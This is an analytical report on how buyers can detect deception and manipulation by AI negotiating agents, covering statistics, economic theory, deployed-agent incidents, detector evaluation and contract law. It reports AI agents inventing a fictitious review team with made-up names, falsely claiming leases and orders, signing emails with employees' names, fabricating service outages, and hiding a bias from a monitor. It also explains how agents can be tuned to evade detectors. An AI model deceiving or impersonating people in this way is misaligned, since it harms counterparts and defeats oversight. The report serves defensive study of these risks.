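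If the bakery reruns a negotiation for a particular van under an alias, however, the dealer sees two interested buyers. The dealer may then raise the price, or honestly tell the bakery that someone else is asking about the van, when the other buyer is the bakery itself. Reruns make more sense for things the dealer has plenty of, such as tyres, or for flour that the bakery orders every month.

Independent quotes avoid this problem, but honest quotes also differ. In JMP's *Price Quotes*, a statistics exercise, two pricing experts independently priced the same twelve orders. One averaged $114.75 and the other $124.33, a gap of about 8%, with no suggestion that either was misleading anyone. Three quotes can therefore give the bakery a rough range for the van and a reason to question a price far outside it, but the bakery can't tell from them that €18,000 is €400 too much. If several dealers rent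 the same AI agent or pricing software, their quotes may also be biased in the same direction.

### How many deals it takes

Suppose a chain of bakeries wants to know whether it pays more for small supplies when it deals with a wholesaler's AI agent than when it deals with the wholesaler's human staff. It compares the average price in two separate groups of deals. The number it needs in each group is approximately:

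n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ difference)²

The spread is the standard deviation of prices within a group, and the difference is the smallest gap the chain wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if there is no real gap. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at 80%.

With an assumed spread of $15 and a difference of $2.50, about the size of the effects in Project Deal:

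n = 2 × 7.84 × 6² ≈ 565

So the chain needs roughly 570 deals in each group, or 1,140 in total. It would need four times as many to detect a gap half as large. If van prices have a spread of €1,500, detecting an overcharge of €400 would take about 220 purchases in each group. A bakery that replaces its van every few years will never make that many purchases, but a large leasing company might.

Paired comparisons need fewer deals because they compare two prices for the same item. Much of the spread in an ordinary group comes from the goods themselves, since a snowboard costs more than a bag of ping-pong balls however well anyone haggles. Subtracting one price for the snowboard from another removes that part. The formula for the number of pairs is:

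n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread of the paired differences ÷ difference)²

In Project Deal, 44 items sold in both mixed runs, once through Opus and once through Haiku. Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average, and the reported p-value of 0.011 implies that the paired differences had a spread of about $9. Detecting a $2.50 gap at that spread takes just over 100 pairs, or just over 200 deals instead of 1,140.

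Pairing reduces the standard error only if the two prices tend to rise and fall together, and a stronger correlation reduces it more. In the JMP exercise, treating the experts' quotes as two unrelated groups gives a gap of $9.58 with a standard error of about $6.80, which could easily be chance. If both experts tended to price the same orders high (a correlation of 0.8, say), pairing would lower the standard error to about $3.90, and the same gap would be statistically significant.

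The chain should also keep records of failed talks. If its agents walk away from the worst offers, the average price of completed deals will look fair even if the wholesaler's agent often tried to overcharge. False alarms add up across suppliers, as they do across messages, so if a supplier stands out, the chain should check a fresh set of its deals before accusing it.

### Customers who pool their results

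Customers who rarely have enough comparable deals of their own can pool them with other customers. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports an audit that did this. Groundwork, an American think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the nonprofit news outlet More Perfect Union to examine prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. In five sessions in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from the same store into their online carts at the same time, took screenshots and stopped before paying. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 provided usable data.

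About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those, the gap between the lowest and highest price averaged 13% and reached 23%. At a Safeway in Seattle, one box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers and $4.89 for 62%. The total price of a basket differed by about 7%. Groundwork Collaborative estimates that this could cost a household of four $1,200 a year, but a household would lose that much only if it always got the highest basket price instead of the lowest.

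The audit concerned price tests, which involved no negotiation and no persuasion by an AI. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart didn't explain who saw higher prices. That fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price groups at random, although a sample of 193 could miss small effects. Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

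One of the audit's findings comes closer to deception. At the Seattle store, all the shoppers could buy another brand of crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it was $5.93 for some, $5.99 for others and $6.69 for the rest. Under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, a discount from a fictitious original price may be deceptive. The audit didn't establish whether any of the three original prices was fictitious, but a shopper who saw only one would have had no reason to question it.

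Posted prices for the same box in the same store at the same moment would normally be identical, so any difference was informative and the auditors didn't need 570 shoppers per group. Haggled prices vary from one conversation to the next, so a pooled audit of AI negotiators would need either many more deals or a better measure than price.

Customers could compare transcripts of their negotiations. Suppose 20 people ask a dealer's AI agent about 20 different vans, and it tells 17 of them that another buyer has just offered €500 more. If most of those vans are still for sale two weeks later, the rival buyers probably didn't exist. Pooling transcripts gives customers some of the information in the dealer's logs without the dealer's cooperation.

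### Cases from deployed negotiators

AI systems already negotiate outside the laboratory. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that agents are negotiating supplier contracts, and Torkildson's *The Debt Collector's AI Voice Agent* (2026) describes synthetic voices that telephone debtors. Yet there seems to be no well-known public case in which a supplier, a shopper or a debtor caught a deployed AI negotiator misleading them. Lesser-known cases may have appeared in complaints, private settlements or the trade press.

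The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such deception is rare. AI agents in simulated businesses have often lied to suppliers, and people in experiments seldom noticed a hidden objective, so real cases could easily go unrecognised. A firm that did discover one might also accept a refund quietly to avoid publicity.

A BMW Toronto customer got into a public dispute over a chatbot's offer, but the chatbot's mistake was in his favour. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, Zach Giacomelli was selling his car back to the dealership when "Quinn" offered him C$27,162.79 by text. A salesperson then told him that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was an error, and the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. Quinn had mixed up the amount Giacomelli owed on the car with the amount the dealership would pay. The dealership honoured the offer after CBC News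 contacted it. Giacomelli hadn't known he was bargaining with an AI, and he found out only because the dealership wanted to withdraw the offer.

Andon Labs has published clearer examples of false statements by agents in real businesses, though its own staff caught most of them. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven office vending machines with more than 500 users. When an Andon Labs employee asked one agent who made sure prices were fair to everyone, it described a pricing and finance team in which at least two people reviewed every change, and it gave four names when asked for them. The team didn't exist, and the agent's reasoning log shows it making up the names. The answer might well have reassured a customer worried about overcharging.

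Later projects by the company produced similar incidents. Luna, an AI that manages a shop in San Francisco, didn't tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, adds that Luna made false claims about signing leases and ordering products. Mona, an AI that runs a café in Stockholm, signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an employee's name because it expected a faster answer. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona used another colleague's name after being told to stop. These incidents involved applicants, reporters and officials rather than price negotiations.

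The closest case to an AI deceiving the other side in a real negotiation dates from December 2022, when the consumer-rights company DoNotPay used a bot, built on an early OpenAI language model, to ask the internet provider Comcast for a discount on an engineer's bill. According to Vice's *ChatGPT Can Negotiate Comcast Bills Down For You*, the bot complained of service outages and lost wages, threatened legal action and won $10 a month off. Nobody had told it about any outages. The company's founder, Joshua Browder, said "It made it up," called the bot "pretty manipulative" and promised that the public version wouldn't invent things.

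This lie became public because Browder disclosed it. Vice mentions no sign that Comcast noticed, and Browder thought a bot handled at least half of Comcast's side of the chat. The FTC later brought a case against DoNotPay, but the FTC's *DoNotPay Letters to Commenters* describe charges about how the company advertised its service to subscribers, not about what the bot told Comcast. Comcast was unusually well placed to catch the lie, since an internet provider can normally check its own records for outages before agreeing to a discount.

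## Theoretical limits of detection

Unlike Comcast, the bakery often has only a transcript, which limits what even a perfect reader can learn. This is partly because deception and manipulation depend on facts that no transcript contains, and because honest and manipulative agents can send the same messages.

### What the formal definitions require

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception that Ward had developed earlier with other colleagues and that is precise enough for a computer to apply. Under this definition, agent S deceives agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it.

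The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it had observed the claim to be false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed.

One example is a small war game. A signaller is 90% likely to be strong and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats. A second player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the second player only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

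If the second player attacks anyone who retreats, a weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends to prevent the attack. If it knew that no attack was coming, it would retreat and get 3 points. The second player treats the signaller as strong and does not attack, but one time in ten the signaller is weak and has deceived it.

Applied to the dealer's claim that the gearbox is new, the definition raises questions like these:

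| Part of the definition | What the bakery would need to know |
|---|---|
| The agent intended the purchase | Would it have said something else if the bakery had been certain to buy? |
| The bakery has a false belief | Is the gearbox old, and would the bakery have acted differently if it had known? |
| The agent does not believe the claim | Would it have acted the same way if it had seen records of an old gearbox? |

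The gearbox's age is an ordinary fact, though the transcript doesn't establish it. The other questions are about what someone would have done in circumstances that never arose.

Sahbane and colleagues also wrote a program that answers such questions by trying every possible state of a game. It detects every deceptive strategy and never flags an honest one. But it needs the full rules, both players' strategies, the payoffs and an honest strategy for comparison, which the bakery will never have for a van sale.

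Manipulation is harder to define formally. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found four elements in existing definitions:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve an objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
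- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent. An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove manipulation, because a system may never act on it. Covertness is also difficult to establish by asking people whether they noticed the influence, since the question itself may prompt them to say they did.

Whether an AI agent harmed a buyer depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose the bakery pays €18,000 after talking to the dealer's AI agent, but would have paid €17,600 after talking to an honest agent and €18,200 after talking to the dealer's human salesperson. For the same transcript, the AI agent cost the bakery €400 compared with the honest agent and saved it €200 compared with the salesperson.

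Researchers such as Smith, Eslami and colleagues can avoid some of these problems in an experiment because they give the agent its hidden objective, whereas the bakery has to infer the objective from the messages.

### Messages that honest agents also send

Bayes' rule shows how much a message should change the bakery's opinion of the agent. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that the agent is manipulative divided by the chance that it is honest:

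odds after the message = odds before the message × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(message | manipulative agent) ÷ P(message | honest agent)

Suppose one in ten dealers' agents is manipulative, so the odds that a given agent is manipulative are 1 to 9. Suppose also that honest agents mention a rival buyer in 20% of negotiations, because sometimes there is one, and manipulative agents mention one in 60%. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so a mention of a rival buyer raises the odds to 3 to 9 and the probability that the agent is manipulative from 10% to 25%.

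If manipulative agents also mentioned rivals in only 20% of negotiations, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 10%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. Such a signal should not change anyone's beliefs. Defending is a neutral signal in the war game, since strong and weak signallers both do it. The second player reasoned correctly and still had a false belief one time in ten.

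The same limit applies to whole transcripts, including their timing and any contradictions. For any detector that uses only the transcript:

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ ½ × the sum, over all possible transcripts, of |P(transcript | manipulative) − P(transcript | honest)|

To see how this works, sort the negotiations into three types and suppose the detector sees only the type.

| Transcript | Honest agents | Manipulative agents | Difference |
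|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a rival buyer | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Mentions only a deadline | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Mentions neither | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Half the sum of the differences is 40 percentage points, so no detector can have a recall more than 40 points above its false-alarm rate. Flagging every mention of a rival reaches this limit, with 60% recall and 20% false alarms. A better AI model might do better by using differences within these types, such as how the agent describes the rival. But if honest and manipulative agents produced every possible transcript equally often, even a perfect model would do no better than guessing.

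Pooling transcripts helps only if manipulative and honest agents behave differently. Suppose a manipulative agent is three times as likely as an honest one to mention a rival, and half as likely not to. If 12 of 20 customers heard about a rival and the mentions are independent, the likelihood ratio is 3^12 × 0.5^8, or about 2,000, which would make manipulation almost certain. If both kinds of agent mention rivals equally often, the ratio stays at 1 however many customers compare transcripts, and they would have to find out whether the rivals existed.

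### Persuading without a false statement

A seller can also influence a rational buyer by choosing what the buyer can learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result to a judge. The same calculation applies to a seller who chooses how a van is inspected and must report the result to the buyer.

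Suppose a bakery is considering a van from a dealer, and 30% of the dealer's vans are good. The bakery gains equally from buying a good van and from turning down a bad one, so it buys if the chance that the van is good is at least half. With no information about the van's condition, the bakery never buys. If the dealer revealed the condition of every van, it would sell 30% of them.

The dealer can sell more by designing a road test that every good van and three in seven bad ones pass. It publishes these pass rates, tests every van and truthfully recommends the ones that pass.

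| Out of 100 vans | Good | Bad | What the bakery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 30 | 30 | Buys |
| Not recommended | 0 | 40 | Doesn't buy |

A recommended van has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for the bakery to buy, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent buyer does what the seller wants. The dealer sells 60 of every 100 vans, although the bakery knows that 70 of them are bad and that the dealer designed the test to maximise sales.

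The figure of three in seven comes from the bakery's threshold. If a share p of the vans is good and a share r of the bad ones passes, the chance that a recommended van is good is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × r)

Setting this to one half gives r = p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 3/7. Sales are then 2p, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a rational buyer would sell more.

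A detector that checked the dealer's statements would find them all true. It might even rate the agent as unusually candid, because the agent advises against 40 vans and is right every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman might tell some types of buyer that a car isn't for them, since the credibility this earns makes the remaining customers more willing to buy. Admissions against the seller's interest are therefore weaker evidence of honesty than they seem.

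Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. The bakery makes the right choice for 70 vans in 100, buying 30 good ones and turning down 40 bad ones. It would also be right for 70 if it ignored the dealer and never bought, so the recommendations leave it no worse off than having no information. With full information it would be right every time, but the dealer chose a test that withheld some of that information. By Carroll and colleagues' criteria, the dealer has an incentive and an intent to influence the bakery, and whether it does harm depends on whether the baseline is no information or full information.

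The dealer is not manipulating the bakery, as this report uses the word, because it does not hide its aim or the test's pass rates, and the bakery can weigh the recommendation correctly. Kamenica (2019) stresses that the theory is about people who understand how the information was produced.

Real customers may not understand the dealer's test. If the bakery assumed that only good vans pass, the same recommendation would mislead it, even though the transcript could be identical to one in which the bakery understood the test. If customers believed every recommendation, the dealer could drop the test and recommend all 100 vans. Those customers would choose correctly 30 times in 100, far less often than if they had ignored the dealer.

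This suggests a check for anyone with records of many sales. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion are probably not fully rational. A leasing company could compare customers who followed a dealer's advice with similar customers who got no advice. If those who followed the advice did worse, they were probably trusting it too much, even if everything the dealer said was true.

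The dealer's strategy also depends on commitment. If the dealer could change the test or its result after seeing each van, it would recommend every van, and a rational bakery would ignore the recommendations. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where commitment is realistic, such as registered drug trials and product trials that customers see for themselves. For an AI agent, attestation could provide commitment by proving that the agent applied the published rule.

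Even a little outside information helps the bakery, because the recommendation leaves it equally willing to buy or refuse. Suppose the bakery's own mechanic judges vans correctly 80% of the time and the dealer hasn't planned for this. If the bakery buys only recommended vans that the mechanic also approves, then out of 100 vans it buys 24 good ones and 6 bad ones, and makes the right choice on 88 instead of 70.

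### When silence is evidence

A more encouraging result in economics concerns sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as they like but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later.

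A seller whose box holds 100 apples will say so to get the full price. A seller with 99 then has the same reason to speak, because a buyer would otherwise group them with sellers who have fewer. The same reasoning applies to each smaller number, so a buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty. A seller who promises "at least six" has exactly six, since one with seven would have said seven.

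Silence is therefore evidence under these conditions. If the dealer could easily prove that the gearbox is new but doesn't, the bakery should assume it isn't new. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misstate them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back and treats the omission as bad news, the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

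The result holds only if the buyer can check claims cheaply after the sale and the seller faces consequences for lying. The buyer must also be sceptical enough to assume the worst, which people in lie-detection experiments generally were not. The bakery could instruct its AI agent to treat unanswered questions about a van's condition as bad news.

To infer a defect from silence, the buyer must also know that the seller knows the item's condition. Suppose half of all vans have a bad gearbox, and the dealer knows the gearbox's condition in 60% of cases. It speaks up only if it knows the gearbox is good. Out of 100 vans, it stays silent about 70, made up of the 30 it knows are bad and the 40 it knows nothing about, 20 of which are bad. Silence therefore raises the chance of a bad gearbox from 50% to 71% (50 out of 70), rather than to 100%.

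A dealer could exploit this uncertainty by keeping repair records from its AI agent, which could then truthfully answer "I don't have that information" about every van. The bakery should ask the dealer which records exist and which the agent can see. It should also ask which tests the dealer chose not to run, because even a sceptical buyer can't force a seller to reveal something it never found out.

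A buyer's limited attention also matters. Milgrom considered a salesman with many facts to report and a buyer who can take in only a few. In one equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its strategy), the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer correctly assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer isn't fooled but still doesn't learn about specific defects, such as rust. An AI agent could help by reading every record, if it could get them.

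### Lies, mistakes and guesses

Suppose the bakery buys the van, and its mechanic finds that the "new" gearbox is ten years old. The agent's claim was false, but the agent may have misread a record or stated a guess as a fact, both of which language models do.

Lies are easier to identify when honest agents make fewer mistakes. Suppose honest agents make a false claim about the gearbox by mistake in 5% of negotiations, and manipulative agents make one deliberately in 40%, giving a likelihood ratio of 8. If one agent in ten is manipulative, proof that the claim was false raises the chance that the agent is manipulative from 10% to 47%. If honest agents made mistakes in only 1% of negotiations, the same proof would raise it to 82%.

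A pattern of false claims is stronger evidence of manipulation than a single false claim. Honest mistakes about a van should favour the buyer about as often as the dealer. If ten customers each found a false statement and nine of the statements favoured the dealer, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since the chance of getting at least nine heads in ten fair coin tosses is about 1%. But customers rarely complain about errors in their favour, so the ten cases would have to come from a review of all deals or a random sample of them.

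Even a one-sided pattern of mistakes doesn't prove that the agent planned anything. Carroll and colleagues discuss why language models often sound authoritative when wrong. Developers train many models on human ratings, and raters may have approved of confident answers without spotting the mistakes. Training for sales could similarly favour mistakes that raise the price, without the agent weighing whether to lie.

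*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares levels of deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A bluffing poker player chooses an action for its effect on the opponent's beliefs.

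They suggest distinguishing the last two by changing what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. The bakery could try this by telling the dealer's agent that deadlines never influence the bakery's decisions. An agent with a learned habit might mention the deadline again, while one that adapts to its target would probably switch to something else. An honest agent might also change the subject, so the test is better evidence of how the agent works than of whether it is honest.

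The bakery overpays by the same amount either way, so it may not care about the difference. The difference matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. A habit should show up again in a test negotiation, but an agent that plans its deception may behave well if it suspects a test.

The formal definition classifies some careless guesses as deception. An agent that would say "the gearbox is new" whatever the records showed does not believe the claim in Sahbane and colleagues' sense, because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the gearbox is new. If it makes the claim to win the sale and the bakery falsely believes it, this counts as deception even without a calculated lie. An agent that misread the repair record does not meet the definition, because it would have said something else if it had read the record correctly.

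### Testing a detector without known cases

To measure a detector's recall, researchers need cases that they know are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that the field lacks such cases for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause false beliefs to achieve something. People who label manipulative messages also often disagree, but even if they all agreed on the definition, they would still have to know what the model believed and wanted.

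Detecting deception is difficult partly because a model that appears to lie may be playing a role. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model guards secret documents under the White House and the president asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When researchers asked the model who was likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often said an AI safety researcher. The test would label the assurance dishonest, though the model may have treated the exercise as fiction.

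Instructions can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first instruction may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but not a lie.

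The dealer's agent could be in the same position if its instructions falsely state that every van has a new gearbox and the agent believes them. The deceiver is then whoever wrote the instructions, and even a probe that read the agent's beliefs perfectly would detect no deception.

Wrong labels distort measurements of a detector's accuracy. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but the model was only play-acting in 40 of them. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag the other 60, so its recall would appear to be 60%. A detector that recognised only play-acting would appear to have 40% recall, even though it caught no real deception.

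Labelling cases from the model's written reasoning solves part of the problem, because a stated plan to mislead is usually unambiguous. But researchers would then label a case as honest if the model planned to mislead without writing the plan down. They could not tell whether a detector had learned to recognise deception in general or only deception that the model writes about. The DeepMind researchers also looked at training models to hold false beliefs, and found that checking whether the training had worked raised the same questions.

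They still think that detection is possible in principle, and that the best evidence is an action that contradicts the model's stated beliefs. A chatbot provides little such evidence because it only writes. A negotiating agent also places orders, requests quotes and reserves stock. If a dealer's agent says that a buyer is coming at noon but offers the noon appointment to someone else, an observer can identify the contradiction without a theory of the model's mind. Studying deception by agents that act in realistic settings may therefore produce better test cases, although researchers would still have to rule out confusion on the agent's part.

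### When the other side adapts

A detector's measured recall describes only its performance on the messages researchers tested it on. If a dealer learns what triggers the detector and changes its agent's messages to avoid it, that figure no longer applies.

In the first section's example, 50 of every 1,000 messages were deceptive, and the detector raised 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If manipulative agents adapt until it flags their deceptive messages only as often as honest ones, 10% of the time, it will raise 5 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Its precision will fall from 32% to 5%, the same as choosing messages at random, and honest negotiators will face as many false accusations as before.

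An agent can come to manipulate buyers without detection even if nobody plans it. A dealer might try several versions of its agent, drop those that set off buyers' detectors, and keep the most profitable of the rest. If a manipulative version passes and earns more than the others, the dealer will keep it, perhaps without knowing why it does well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. Carroll and colleagues mention the law in discussing AI training.

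Training can have the same effect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda describe an experiment by other researchers in which a model summarised loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which avoided the penalty and kept the bias. It's unclear whether the model planned this or acquired a habit, but the monitor missed the bias in either case.

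However, avoiding detection limits how often a manipulative agent can lie. If manipulative agents can mention rivals in no more than 20% of negotiations without standing out, they can no longer lie about rivals in 60%. The detector therefore reduces lying even though it can't identify a liar. This protection is incomplete, because an agent could save its lies for the customers most likely to believe them. Customers could check for this by comparing how often the agent mentions rivals to different types of buyer.

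A detector should therefore look for features that the manipulation needs to work. Exclamation marks are easy to remove, but a false claim about the gearbox is harder to drop because it is what persuades the buyer to pay more. The e-book experiment also suggests that concealment can reduce a seller's sales.

Honest agents may also adapt. If detectors flag every mention of a rival buyer, honest dealers might stop mentioning real ones, and the bakery could lose a van it would have paid more for. A mention of a rival would then be stronger evidence of manipulation, but only because honest dealers had stopped giving buyers useful information.

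### Evidence that the seller can't easily imitate

The limits set by likelihood ratios apply to a given set of evidence, and the bakery can often get more. Suppose manipulative agents have learned to mention rivals exactly as often as honest ones, so a mention leaves the chance of manipulation at 10%. The bakery asks to see the rival's written offer, with the name covered. Honest agents can produce one 70% of the time, and manipulative agents 5% of the time.

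The chance that the agent is manipulative falls below 1% if it produces the offer and rises to 26% if it doesn't. A 26% chance is too low to justify an accusation, since some honest dealers have received an offer only by phone, but it is a good reason not to raise the bid. The request helps because it is easier for an honest agent to satisfy than for a dishonest one. The bakery should look for requests like this and, where it can, choose evidence that the dealer doesn't control, such as an inspection by the bakery's own mechanic.

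Some claims are too expensive to check, including many about how well someone has looked after a van. Grossman suggests that a warranty can replace proof in these cases, as long as both sides can see whether the van breaks down. Suppose a van that runs is worth €20,000 to the bakery and one that breaks down is worth €14,000. A full warranty would pay the bakery the €6,000 difference if the van broke down. This warranty costs the dealer €300 on average if the van has a 5% chance of breaking down, and €2,400 if the chance is 40%.

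In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty has poor goods, so every seller offers a full warranty. The basic version assumes that buyers can't affect the risk of a breakdown, but a bakery with a full warranty might drive carelessly. The dealer also has to be solvent when the bakery makes a claim. With those qualifications, a warranty protects the bakery whatever the agent intended, as the refund clause does in the flour contract.

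Repeated dealings give a seller another reason to be honest. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, discuss reputation as a private way of making sure that firms keep their contracts when no outside party enforces them. In simple terms, a lie is unprofitable if:

chance of discovery × value of the business lost > gain from the lie

A lie that earns the seller €400 and that customers discover 2% of the time is unprofitable only if discovery would cost the seller more than €20,000. The bakery can lower this threshold by checking claims at random. If it properly checks one claim in five, and the seller can't predict which, the chance of discovery is at least 20% and the threshold falls to €2,000. Knowing the rule doesn't help the seller, because the rule doesn't depend on how the message is worded.

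A year of deliveries will test the flour mill's promise of priority, so reputation works better for that promise than for lies that customers never discover, such as an invented rival buyer. The bakery still needs a firm price limit to protect itself against those lies.

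## What contract law and AI law ask a party to prove

Suppose the bakery pays €18,000 for the van, then discovers that the gearbox is ten years old and that the rival buyer never existed. English and American contract law have no general claim for manipulation, so the bakery would have to sue on one of several older legal grounds, which differ a lot in what they require.

| Ground | What the bakery has to show | Must it prove what the dealer knew? |
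|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The contract described the gearbox as new, and it wasn't | No |
| Misrepresentation | A false statement of fact helped persuade it to sign | No |
| Fraud | The same, plus dishonesty | Yes: knowledge that the statement was false, or indifference to whether it was true |
| Undue influence | Someone abused its trust or wore down its judgement | Usually not |
| Unconscionability | The dealer exploited a weak position to get very one-sided terms | Sometimes |
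| Mistake | It misunderstood the terms themselves | Yes, or that the dealer should have known of the mistake |

The usual standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", though many American states require stronger proof of fraud. In an example from the previous section, proof that the gearbox claim was false raised the chance that the agent was manipulative from 10% to 47%, just short of that standard. Courts don't decide cases on base rates alone, but a bakery with no other evidence of dishonesty would probably lose a fraud claim. It would, however, already have the false statement it needs to claim misrepresentation.

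### False statements and half-truths

In England, a party can generally cancel a contract if a false statement of fact induced it to sign, even if the statement was an honest mistake. To avoid paying damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the party that made the statement must prove that it believed the statement, and had reasonable grounds to believe it, until the contract was made. A dealer whose AI agent falsely told a buyer that a car had a new gearbox would find that difficult, especially if nobody at the dealership had read the message. American courts generally allow a party to cancel if the misrepresentation was either fraudulent or important to the deal, and the party was justified in relying on it.

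A true statement can still be a misrepresentation. In Dimmock v Hallett (1866), the seller of an estate described its farms as let but left out that the tenants had given notice to leave. The same reasoning would probably cover a seller who says of a van, "It hasn't broken down once since March," if the van had sat unused in the yard since then.

A seller is usually not liable for merely staying silent. In Smith v Hughes (1871), a buyer of oats thought he was getting old ones and got new ones, and the judges held that a seller need not correct such a mistake if he did nothing to cause it. The bakery should therefore ask about the gearbox directly, because it can sue if the seller gives a false answer but often can't if the seller just says nothing.

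To prove fraud in English law, a party must show that the speaker knew the statement was false, didn't believe it, or didn't care whether it was true (Derry v Peek, 1889). An honest belief defeats the claim, even if it was careless.

A buyer who doubted a seller's statement can still win a claim over it. In Zurich Insurance v Hayward (2016), an insurer suspected that an injured worker was exaggerating but settled his claim for about £135,000. His neighbours later revealed that he had recovered before the settlement, and the UK Supreme Court let the insurer undo the agreement. So a bakery that bought the van after its detector raised an alarm may still have a claim, at least in England. An American court might ask whether the bakery was still justified in relying on the statement.

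### Sales talk, bluffs and invented buyers

Courts treat "the best van on the market" as sales talk rather than a statement of fact. They have also long tolerated bluffs about negotiating limits, whether or not those bluffs are ethical. In Vernon v Keys (1810), a buyer falsely told a seller that his partners would not pay more than a certain sum, and the court refused to treat this as deceit.

Inventing a rival offer is riskier for the seller. In Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers (1996), a broker made up competing bids for a block of shares. The House of Lords awarded the buyer more than £10 million, although most of the loss came from an unrelated fraud that later sank the share price. In Kabatchnick v Hanover-Elm (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a higher rival offer. These courts could therefore treat the bakery's rival buyer as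 fraud, even though the case may be disputed in ethics.

The bakery would also have to show how much the lie cost it. An English court readily infers that a lie told to win a deal helped to win it, so the bakery need not reconstruct the whole negotiation to establish liability. Proving the amount of the loss is harder. In Clef Aquitaine v Laporte (2000), a supplier had lied to a distributor about the lowest prices it charged others. The distributor had still made a profit, but it recovered the extra amount it had paid because it could show that it would have got better prices without the lie. The bakery would need similar evidence that the dealer would have accepted €17,600, such as the dealer's instructions to its agent, which might contain that figure.

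### Pressure and misplaced trust

Guilt trips and false urgency may involve no provable falsehood. Odorizzi v Bloomfield School District (1966) is probably the closest that contract law comes to counting tactics. School officials in California visited a teacher at home after his arrest, when he had not slept for about 40 hours, and got him to resign. The court listed signs of excessive pressure, including an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, several persuaders against one person, and a claim that there was no time to consult a lawyer. It required several of these signs together, and the target also had to be unusually vulnerable at the time. An owner haggling over a van on an ordinary weekday would rarely meet this test.

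Undue influence fits a dishonest adviser better. Under Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (2001), if a person shows that they placed trust in someone and that the resulting deal calls for an explanation, the other side must usually justify the deal. A purchasing assistant that secretly favours one supplier resembles a dishonest adviser, but a court would have to decide whether trust in a chatbot counts as trust in the company behind it.

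In the leading American case, Williams v Walker-Thomas Furniture (1965), the court described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice combined with terms that unreasonably favour the seller. A buyer who overpaid by €400 for a van that other dealers also sell is unlikely to prove both.

### A wrong answer saved in a screenshot

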